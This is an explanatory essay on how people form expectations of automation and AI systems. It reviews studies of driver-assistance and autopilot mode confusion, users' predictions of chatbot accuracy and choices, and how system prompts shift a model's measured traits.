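Airline pilots faced this problem decades earlier. An airliner's autopilot and autothrottle, which controls engine power, have many modes and sometimes switch between them without a direct command from the pilot. In the early 1990s, the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by this automation and then tested airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but gaps in their knowledge could cause trouble in unusual situations when time was short.

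These professionals had trained on the system and used it at work, but like the new ACC owners, they knew its normal functions much better than its limits. Routine use provides constant practice with normal operation, so a person can become fluent in it without ever testing their beliefs about how the system behaves in other conditions.

Mode confusion contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco on July 6, 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying had nearly 10,000 hours of experience but fewer than 50 in a 777, and an instructor was supervising him.

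According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the plane was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode that made it start climbing toward the higher altitude set on the control panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into "hold" mode, in which it no longer controls speed. The crew expected the autothrottle to maintain their target speed of 137 knots, but their speed fell to about 103 knots shortly before impact.

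The NTSB concluded that the pilot had misunderstood how the autopilot and the autothrottle worked together. It also blamed the crew for not monitoring the speed, and listed fatigue, the complexity of the automation, and inadequate explanations in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training among the contributing factors. The false expectation helps to explain why experienced pilots paid too little attention to something as basic as speed, because people check less often on a job they believe the machine is doing.

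Like the drivers who hit the garbage bag, the Asiana crew had evidence in front of them that they needed to act. The cockpit displays showed the autothrottle's mode and the falling speed, but the crew noticed the low speed too late to recover.

### Training, displays and practice with failures

Drivers learn about a system's limits when they encounter them. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) had drivers use adaptive cruise control (ACC) in four simulator sessions about a week apart and answer questions about it after each. According to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, the drivers' understanding improved with experience, and those who met rare situations that challenge ACC understood it better than those who met only routine ones. A simulator can safely expose drivers in an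 afternoon to situations they might not meet for years on the road.

In Beggiato's simulator, honest instructions also prepared drivers for a limit the first time it came up. Even exaggerated warnings lowered trust only at first, so a manufacturer that lists every limit seems to risk little long-term loss of trust. Since drivers forget limits they don't encounter, Beggiato and colleagues recommend that cars remind them periodically, but did not test such reminders.

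Monsaingeon and colleagues had forty drivers use partial automation in a simulator over three weeks. Some had a basic visual display, and others had one that also used sounds and steering-wheel feedback and showed when the automation was approaching a limit. The second display improved drivers' knowledge of the automation and, in some situations, their mode awareness. But the extra knowledge did not always lead to better driving when the automation switched off.

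Victor and colleagues found much the same, as more than a quarter of drivers still crashed despite training and reminders. They recommend that designers either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver to step in, or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and has to share in the driving throughout. The second option would mean giving up some of the convenience people buy these systems for. The first requires more capable automation, but the NTSB's analysis of flight 214 shows how it might help. The Boeing 777 could engage its autothrottle automatically when speed became too low, but not in "hold" mode. The NTSB estimated that if this function had worked in that mode, it would probably have increased power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the crash.

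## Whether a chatbot will answer correctly

People can ask a chatbot about anything from tax law to knitting, so nobody can test it on everything first. Users have to judge from the answers they have already seen whether it will get the next one right. Adaptive cruise control, by contrast, does one task, and its main limits fit on a page or two of the owner's manual.

### From one question to another

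Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this judgment the human generalization function. A person sees how a language model answered one question and forms a belief about how likely it is to answer a different question correctly. The researchers measured how much the first answer matters:

change in belief = estimate for question B after seeing the answer to question A − estimate for question B before

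Researchers surveyed online workers, using questions from two collections used to test language models. The questions covered 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and tracking objects that change places. A worker first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise the estimate. The survey didn't name the model. Each worker did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgments.

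When the researchers paired questions at random, most estimates didn't change. A user could therefore watch a chatbot answer history questions for weeks and still have only a first guess about how well it does arithmetic. To get enough changes to study, the researchers trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds and used more of those. Changes are therefore much more common in their data than they would be among random pairs.

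The changes were regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn from the earlier judgments to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it told them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the answer to question A was correct. Its predictions also suggest that people react more to failures than to successes. For example, it predicted that few people would raise their expectations for a hard chemistry question after seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about color, but more would lower them if the model got the color question wrong.

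### Why a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how these inferences can go wrong. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. The second is also perfect at arithmetic and can do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is better by any ordinary test, because it can do everything the first can, plus multivariable calculus.

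A user who tries the first model finds that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. A user who sees the second model solve arithmetic and multivariable calculus problems may conclude that it can do all math. Suppose each user has 100 questions of each kind.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 (arithmetic) | 300 (all three kinds) |
| Correct answers | 100 | 200 |
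| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 100% | 67% |

The better model has the lower accuracy because its user asks it questions it can't answer. The user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the weaker model scores 100 and the better one scores 200 − 100*c*, which is lower only when *c* is greater than 1. Mistakes are often that harmful in medicine or law, but rarely when someone is brainstorming ideas for a party.

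The researchers found a real case of this kind with Llama-2 70B, an openly available model that Meta released in 2023. The model correctly worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after some teammates traded places. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. If a user will use a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. If the user needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

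This last result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4's score means that people expected it to be right on about 62% of those questions, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. With only 500 pairs of questions per model, a gap that small could well be luck. The researchers also used BERT to predict what people would believe instead of asking them directly. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability did not help people foresee its mistakes.

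One reason to expect this is that a stronger model gives more correct answers, and each one can raise people's expectations for other questions, including the ones it will get wrong.

### Expecting AI to struggle where people struggle

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make these inferences by human projection. They treat what is hard for people as hard for the AI too. (Expecting an AI to choose what one would choose oneself is a separate assumption, self-projection.) In their model, a person's idea of how hard a task is for an AI mixes two things:

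expected difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ (lambda) is the degree of projection. At 0, the person judges the AI on its own terms, and at 1, they judge it exactly as they would a human.

To test for projection, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for humans doesn't predict whether the AI will succeed. They took 414 multiple-choice math problems from international school tests, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, from those nearly everyone solves to those nearly everyone misses.

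Then 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success and 222 others predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and, for each one, estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the other person had answered it correctly. Participants could earn more money for more accurate estimates.

| | Predictions for a person | Predictions for ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest problems | 85% | 90% |
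| Hardest problems | 30% | 65% |
| Average of all predictions | 64% | 80% |
| Actual success rate | 67% | 82% |

People's predictions of ChatGPT's accuracy were almost exactly right on average, but they misjudged which problems it would get wrong. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, and would have been closer on both if they had predicted 82% for every problem.

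Human difficulty affected predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as predictions for a person. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, expectations of a correct answer fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person. This could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto an AI, or that they project it fully but think of ChatGPT as a very good student who will get most problems right, easy or hard. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Those participants' expectations for a person fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT, which supports the second explanation.

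How hard a problem was for people also affected how much they changed their expectations after seeing ChatGPT's result on it. After making a prediction about a hard problem, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved a different problem and could revise their estimate. Seeing it solve a problem that almost nobody could do raised expectations by about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that almost everybody could do. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

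These inferences make sense for people, because someone who can't do fourth-grade arithmetic is unlikely to pass a high-school exam. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational even for an AI, since most users know little about how a system works and have to base their predictions on something. Starting from what people can do may even lead users to the right answer faster when an AI's difficulties resemble ours, but ChatGPT's difficulties on these problems did not.

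### Better and more even than people

Someone who thinks of an AI as a very good student expects it to be good at most subjects. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found signs of this in a trivia experiment. The AI systems and their human counterparts had equally uneven abilities, but workers expected an AI's scores in art history, video games, cities and math to be much more closely related than a person's, even after seeing the actual scores.

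Workers who assessed low-scoring AI systems began by expecting too much overall, although their estimates for math and video games were too low. After seeing the first results, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though they should have raised those for math and video games. By the end, their estimates differed more between topics but were still too close to the AI's overall average.

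To analyze these beliefs, Kelly and colleagues adapted item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty:

expected score = *f*(perceived ability − perceived difficulty)

A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted the workers' estimates better than one with a single general ability. So the workers noticed that an AI is better at some topics than others, but they underestimated the differences.

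Workers also relied less on their own experience when judging an AI than when judging another person. If they thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they expected another person to have done badly too, but they expected the AI to score about the same as on any other set. This projection seems weaker than what Dreyfuss and Raux found, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. Kelly and colleagues asked for one estimate per set of 12 questions of mixed difficulty, while Dreyfuss and Raux asked about one problem at a time, which makes its difficulty hard to ignore.

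### Sixty decisions with feedback

If people think of an AI as just more or less able than a person, they should tend to use it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux prove a version of this for someone who judges how hard a task is for an AI entirely by how hard it is for people. If this person learns that an AI does better than people on hard problems, they conclude that it is more able and so must also do better on easy ones. They would see no reason to use it only for the hard ones, even when that is the best choice.

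The researchers then tested whether feedback would correct this. Participants were given 60 math problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. For each one, they picked either the AI or a random person to solve it and then learned whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems at each level.

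The best choice was to use people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the others, which would solve 14.4 of the 20 problems on average. Using the AI for everything would solve 13.2, and using people for everything would solve 10.1.

The researchers presented the same AI in two ways. For some participants, it was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and seemed to type out its answers. For others, it was a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to human qualities.

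| Final choice | Human-like presentation (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| Best choice | 55% | 73% |

After 60 rounds of feedback, a third of the people who met Morgan still used it for problems on which people did better. The black-box group was less likely to make this mistake. That group also expected less of the AI from the start, but the difference between the groups stayed about the same after the researchers adjusted for this.

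Projection can't explain all of the 34%, because the feedback was noisy. Suppose someone with no preconceptions tries the AI on 15 of the grade-school problems and people on the other 15. By luck alone, the AI will do at least as well as people about 30% of the time. Luck doesn't explain why the presentation mattered, since both groups faced the same odds, but it means some participants may have reasoned sensibly from misleading results. The mistake also did little harm, losing them about one problem in 20.

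The evidence that the black box reduced overuse is stronger than the evidence that it led to better choices. In an earlier round with 309 people, it also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Participants in that round weren't told which problems were at grade-school level, and Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them misjudged which ones people would find easier. They added the labels for the second round, which produced the figures in the table.

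Many companies give their chatbots names and a conversational manner, which can make people trust them more. If this experiment is a good guide, these features also encourage users to expect chatbots to be good and bad at the same things as people.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Projection can also make people give up on a useful chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on ParentData.org. Dewey compares each question with a set of questions and answers checked by the site's staff, and shows the answer that seems to fit best. When it makes a mistake, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

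In 2024, the researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. One group saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones. For example, when a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, explaining where to install it is a more understandable mistake than recommending a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

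Estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly fell 80% further among participants who saw the strange mistakes than among those who saw the more understandable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the second. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. That is only about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in stated preference.

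Dreyfuss and Raux argue that these parents drew the wrong conclusion. A person who answered a question about car seats by discussing baby food would seem incompetent, but Dewey doesn't judge how similar two texts are in the way people do, and most of its answers are useful. Their argument seems right for someone who knows how Dewey works, but the participants didn't know and had seen only five answers. It was not obviously foolish for them to take a bizarre mistake as a sign of deeper problems.

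Strange mistakes are also easy to spot, which helps users. A parent who asks for a car seat and is shown baby food will notice the error, but might not notice a fluent answer to a slightly different question. Users who abandon a chatbot over its oddest errors could end up preferring one whose errors are harder to catch.

### Judging an answer by how it sounds

Once a chatbot has answered, users can also look for signs that the answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

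A language model assigns each possible answer a probability that users normally don't see. The researchers used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. They then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and checked which had the higher confidence.

| | How often the right answer got the higher confidence |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| People reading the model's usual explanation | 59–60% |
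| The models' own probabilities | 75–78% |

The systems therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

People were also too confident in the answers to the exam questions, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the chosen questions right. Someone who knew how often these models are usually right would therefore have expected too many correct answers. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

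In a second experiment, the researchers had the models vary how sure they sounded ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and how long their explanations were. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, which is reasonable, but also when the explanation was longer. For a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, they gave the right one the higher estimate 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time with no explanation, only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. The difference is too small to show that long explanations made the estimates worse, but there was no sign that they helped.

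In that experiment, the confidence of the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the data, keeping only the cases in which the two matched. In these cases, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that a chatbot would be easier to judge if it said "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. But nobody in the study used a chatbot that consistently did this, and people might respond differently to one after seeing how often it was wrong when it said it was unsure.

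People can recognize that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. For the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People's own answers were no more accurate even when the model's wording matched its confidence. The questions were too hard for most participants, so a well-placed warning would have helped mainly by prompting them to consult a textbook or an expert, which the experiment didn't allow.

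### Whether the problem is shrinking

Language models have improved greatly since these experiments, and a user who expects a correct answer is now right much more often. But the remaining mistakes may be no easier to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic theory to explain why. "Jagged" is a common term for the uneven abilities of AI systems, which may do well at one task and badly at another that looks much the same.

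Gans compares a model's abilities to a bridge. The pillars are tasks the model has learned to do, and longer planks between them sag more. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 meters and 8 meters, the average span is 5 meters, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length. Averaged over the distance someone walks, the span is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Similarly, an arbitrary task is more likely to fall in a large gap between learned tasks than in a small one, so a user will find the model less reliable than an average over the gaps suggests.

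Doubling the number of pillars shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance. A person who could see the pillars would cross only the short spans, and so could benefit from a bridge too dangerous to cross blindfolded. Users usually can't see where a model's gaps are, so they have to learn from experience. Gans shows that this learning can be slow when tasks differ in many ways.

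This is a theory, not a measurement, and it assumes that a larger model's extra knowledge is scattered at random. Developers can instead find the largest gaps in a model's knowledge and fill them, and they seem to have done so for some well-known weaknesses. For example, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text-based trick questions. Its website once claimed that they outscored every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed that claim out.

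In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps that remain. (This is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not Markelle Kelly, who led the trivia experiment.) Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, many of them about pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 recent models answered each question several times.

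The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. People averaged 90.8% on the original question from each group, even though the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people who tried them answered correctly. By this measure, the best models now outperform people on tasks chosen because people find them easy.

The strictest measure counts a group of four variants only if the model answers each variant correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models did this for 86% of the groups on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

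If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over all the questions, it will be right 16 times in a row for only 0.97^16 = 61% of the groups. The actual figure is 86%, which means that the mistakes cluster on certain questions, and users can learn to expect them there. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. It is therefore useful to double-check a model's answers about pictures, though this may change with newer models.

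Some answers remain unpredictable despite the clusters. A model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, and then even a user who knows the question is risky can't tell which answer they will get.

The test can't show how often models fail in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong. A failure also had to look absurd coming from such a capable system, so the test is a collection of mistakes that people would not expect. It measured the models' answers and not people's predictions, so it doesn't show whether users have learned to anticipate such mistakes.

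Chatbots' mistakes may have become more surprising because of human projection. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants raised their expectations most when ChatGPT solved something hard for people. Oran Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has since reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a programming contest for university students. Someone who hears this and thinks of AI as a very good student will not expect it to miscount coffee mugs.

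Rare mistakes also give users less to learn from. The people who learned to predict Vicki, the question-answering program from 2017, saw it fail about 21 times in 50 tries. A user of a chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time would have to ask about 700 questions to see as many failures, and would have to recognize each one without being told.

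## What a chatbot will choose, and how a system prompt will change it

Many requests to a chatbot, unlike history questions, have no correct answer that a user can look up. The best amount to give to charity or bet on a risky investment, for example, depends on what the user wants. To decide whether to leave such choices to a chatbot, a user has to predict what it will choose and compare that with their own preferences.

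*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested these predictions in January 2025 with 300 online workers in the United States. Participants first made nine choices for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They decided how much to bet, how much extra they would want in return for waiting longer for a payment, how much to give to a stranger, and how to play two games. They then predicted an AI chatbot's average choice in the same nine problems and a new one. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but participants weren't told its name. They did see its instructions, which told it to answer for a busy user. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice earned 10 cents.

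### Predictions close to the human average

In one problem, participants could give away part of 100 tokens. They gave 27.27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 31.68, but GPT-4o gave 48.94. He and colleagues score the average prediction by whether it is closer to the AI's choice or to people's own:

relative accuracy = 1 − (distance to AI's choice) / (distance to AI's choice + distance to people's choice)

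Here the average prediction is 17.26 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4.41 from people's, so relative accuracy is 1 − 17.26/21.67 = 0.20. The score would be 1 if the prediction matched GPT-4o's choice and 0 if it matched people's. Participants correctly expected GPT-4o to be more generous than they were, but expected only a fifth of the real difference.

This was their best result. Relative accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine problems.

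| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away part of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 |
| Bet part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance to triple the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Tokens in 60 days that would be as good as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
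| Guess two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each player got 80 tokens if both cooperated and 70 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 90 and the other got 60. A player therefore earned 10 more tokens by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. Participants thought the chatbot, GPT-4o, was about as likely to cooperate as to defect, but it nearly always defected. If someone who wanted to cooperate had let it play for them, it would usually have defected.

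The score doesn't account for direction, so the result for the bet looks better than it was. GPT-4o bet much less than people did, but participants predicted that it would bet more. They still scored 0.15 because their prediction was only slightly above the human average. They would have been more accurate if they had predicted that it would bet the same amount as people.

A chatbot can choose differently from people and do better. In the guessing game, the winning number was two-thirds of the average guess, or about 34, so GPT-4o's guess of 24 was closer than the participants' average of 51. Participants did not predict that it would play better than they did.

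### Expecting the AI to share one's tastes

Participants also tended to expect the chatbot to choose what they had chosen (self-projection). Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 tokens more than other participants predicted. People who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma put the chatbot's chance of cooperating about 15 percentage points higher than defectors did. He et al. found the same tendency in all nine problems.

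All participants were predicting the same chatbot's average choices, so the correct predictions were the same for everyone, whatever their own tastes. A generous person and a selfish person should have given the same answer if both knew how GPT-4o behaves.

The tenth problem asked how much of 200 tokens the chatbot would give away, and participants who had been generous in the other giving problems predicted a more generous chatbot. They had not faced this choice themselves, which makes it less likely that they were simply repeating earlier answers from memory. Their bets in the risk problems were much less closely related to this prediction, so participants seem to have projected their generosity in particular.

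He and colleagues describe a person's prediction with a formula that can be rearranged as a weighted average:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ − *r*) × average person's choice + *r* × AI's actual choice

Here ρ (rho) measures self-projection, and *r* measures how much people know about the AI's real behavior. In the task of giving away part of 100 tokens, the estimated weights are 0.35 for ρ and 0.20 for *r*, which leaves 0.45 for the average person's choice. So people's predictions reflected their own tastes, some knowledge of the chatbot, and an assumption that it would choose like a typical person, much as people assume that problems hard for humans are hard for an AI. These weights describe a pattern in the answers, and participants may not have calculated anything. Their own choices explained only 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions, depending on the problem.

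The instructions may have encouraged participants to project their own preferences onto the chatbot. They said the chatbot was choosing for a user, so a participant could reasonably have imagined being that user and expected a good assistant to do what they would want. The participant's mistake would then be overestimating how well the chatbot could guess a stranger's wishes.

People don't always assume that an AI is like a person. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do various tasks. Across 60 tasks, the ratings for humans and for AI were unrelated. For example, people expected humans, but not an AI, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter.

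The researchers also asked five language models, including GPT-4o, how motivated they were to do each task. The models' answers had a correlation of 0.39 with people's ratings for AI and 0.47 with their ratings for humans, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The difference is small for 60 tasks, but there is no sign that people predicted the models better by treating them as different from humans. For instance, the models reported high motivation for the animal shelter task. The models' self-reports may not match their behavior, although Nahum and colleagues found that models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher.

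### Experience with AI, and predictions about people

He et al. found that participants who used AI tools at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o no more accurately than those who used them less, and that paying subscribers did no better than everyone else. Typical errors were around a third of the range of possible answers. If frequent users had any advantage, it was unlikely to be more than about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Frequent users and subscribers also did not project their own tastes onto GPT-4o significantly less than other participants did.

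People may still be able to learn to predict a chatbot's choices. Participants got no feedback during the experiment, so their answers show what they expected beforehand. People may learn little about these choices from everyday use, since someone who uses a chatbot to write emails never sees how it plays a prisoner's dilemma. The workers in the trivia experiment changed their estimates quickly once they saw an AI's scores, and participants here might have done the same if they had seen GPT-4o's choices.

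In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new people, who predicted other participants' choices instead of a chatbot's. Their average predictions were much more accurate. For example, they predicted that 56% of people would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55% did. But they projected their own tastes onto other people about as strongly as the first group had onto the chatbot.

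People's predictions can be biased and still be accurate on average. If everyone predicted that others would choose what they themselves had chosen, the average prediction would exactly match the average choice, even though many individual predictions would be far off. The accurate averages therefore don't show that individuals were good at predicting other people. When people predict an AI that chooses differently from humans, their errors no longer cancel out.

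### Why people might delegate too much

If people think that a chatbot shares their preferences more than it does, they may let it make decisions they should make themselves. He and colleagues call this over-delegation and use a mathematical model to show how it could happen. In the model, a person can study the details of a decision before choosing, choose without studying them, or leave the decision to an AI. Studying the details takes effort but lets the person choose well. The person's loss grows with the square of the distance between the final choice and what would have suited them.

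Suppose the AI always chooses what would suit the average person, and someone's ideal choice is 10 units away from that. Their loss from delegating is the squared distance, 10² = 100. But if their self-projection is 0.4, they expect the AI's choice to be 40% of the way toward their own ideal, which would leave a distance of 6 and a loss of only 36. If they would lose 60 by studying the decision and 120 by choosing blindly, they will delegate and lose 100 instead of 60.

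| | Somewhat unusual tastes | More unusual tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average person's ideal | 10 | 15 |
| Loss they expect from delegating | 6² = 36 | 9² = 81 |
| Cost of studying the decision | 60 | 60 |
| What they do | Delegate | Study it |
| What they actually lose | 100 | 60 |

The person with more unusual tastes ends up better off because they can see that the AI won't suit them. If their expectations had been accurate, both people would have studied the decision and lost 60.

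Expecting an AI to choose like a typical person can also mean that a better-aligned AI leaves its users worse off, because they trust it enough to delegate when they shouldn't. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, the AI's choice is 50 units from what they want, and the loss from delegating is the square of this difference. If people anticipate only a fifth of the difference, they expect to lose 10² = 100 by delegating, so they study the decision instead and lose only 60 in effort. A new version reduces the difference to 35. People now expect to lose 7² = 49, so they delegate, and actually lose 35² = 1,225.

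Over-delegation follows from the model but wasn't observed, because the experiment measured predictions and never let participants delegate anything. Users may distrust AI for other reasons, or take a decision back after seeing a result they dislike. The model also assumes that the AI doesn't know what makes this user different from others. Telling a chatbot about one's preferences helps, but He and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to whatever the user leaves out.

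### What may outlast GPT-4o

He et al. expect self-projection to persist after GPT-4o, however good later systems become, because it depends on people with different tastes predicting the same system. They are less sure that the other bias will persist, because newer models may behave more as people expect.

The researchers also gave the problems to three other models of the time, and the answers varied enormously.

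| | People's prediction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 32 | 49 | 31 | 89 | 0 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 51% | 10% | 93% | 0% | 50% |

People were almost exactly right about how much GPT-4o mini would give away and how often Gemini 1.5 Flash would cooperate. This looks like luck, since they didn't know which model they were predicting. The two OpenAI models had similar names but played the prisoner's dilemma in nearly opposite ways, so a user who had learned how one behaves could be badly wrong about the other.

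All of these models are now old. The researchers also had GPT-4o answer without working through the problem, and a model that reasons first might choose differently. The GPT-4o figures are therefore a poor guide to what a current chatbot would do with someone's money.

### Predicting the effect of a system prompt

A deployer has to predict both how a chatbot will behave and how their instructions will change its behavior. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people in the United States to write a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. Before talking to it, participants predicted its behavior on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as one running from sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear) to honest.

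The researchers compared these ratings with measurements from inside the model. To measure empathy, they first had the model respond under opposite instructions, such as to show compassion or to be detached. They recorded its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text, and subtracted the average for one kind of response from the average for the other. The result is a direction that stands for empathy. They then measured how far a participant's system prompt pushed the model in that direction:

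trait score = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

Here **a** is the list of activations at the end of the system prompt, **b** is the direction for the trait, and ‖**b**‖ is its length. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the highest score from prompts designed to express the trait as strongly as possible was 1.

The researchers treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits and could analyze 15 of the 16. Participants had some idea of what their prompts would do, since those who expected more of a trait tended to get more of it. But their ratings differed significantly from the measured level for 11 of the 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be less sycophantic and more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the measurements indicated.

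Participants overestimated how encouraging the chatbot would be by an average of 1.19 times the standard deviation of their errors. If those errors followed a bell curve, about 88% of participants expected more encouragement than the researchers measured. Participants underestimated sycophancy by a smaller average of 0.42 standard deviations, so under the same assumption about two-thirds expected too little of it.

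The evidence is mixed on whether this is an optimism bias, as Karny and colleagues describe it. Participants' largest error was to underestimate how serious the chatbot would be, and seriousness is neither good nor bad. They also slightly underestimated how respectful it would be and overestimated how antisocial, which is pessimistic. Expecting too much honesty and too little sycophancy may be a single error counted twice, because "honest" and "sycophantic" were opposite ends of one scale.

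Some of the apparent overestimates may also come from how the researchers matched the two scales. A participant who answered 9 out of 10 for encouragement may have meant "very encouraging", while a measured score of 0.9 means almost as encouraging as the most extreme prompts the researchers could generate.

A more basic limit is that the researchers compared predictions with the chatbot's activations, not with what it said. In test prompts written for each trait, the activation scores tracked the trait's intended strength well for empathy and toxicity, moderately for sycophancy, and poorly for hallucination (making things up). Participants who predicted an honest chatbot may therefore have been right even if its honesty score was low. To find out, people would have to read and rate the conversations.

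After making their predictions, about half the participants saw a chart of their chatbot's trait scores. The study can't show whether the chart improved their predictions, because they didn't predict the traits again. Participants who saw the chart rated their own ability to predict unintended behavior after chatting no higher than those who didn't see it. People in both groups averaged about 1.6 versions of their prompt and ended up with similar chatbots.

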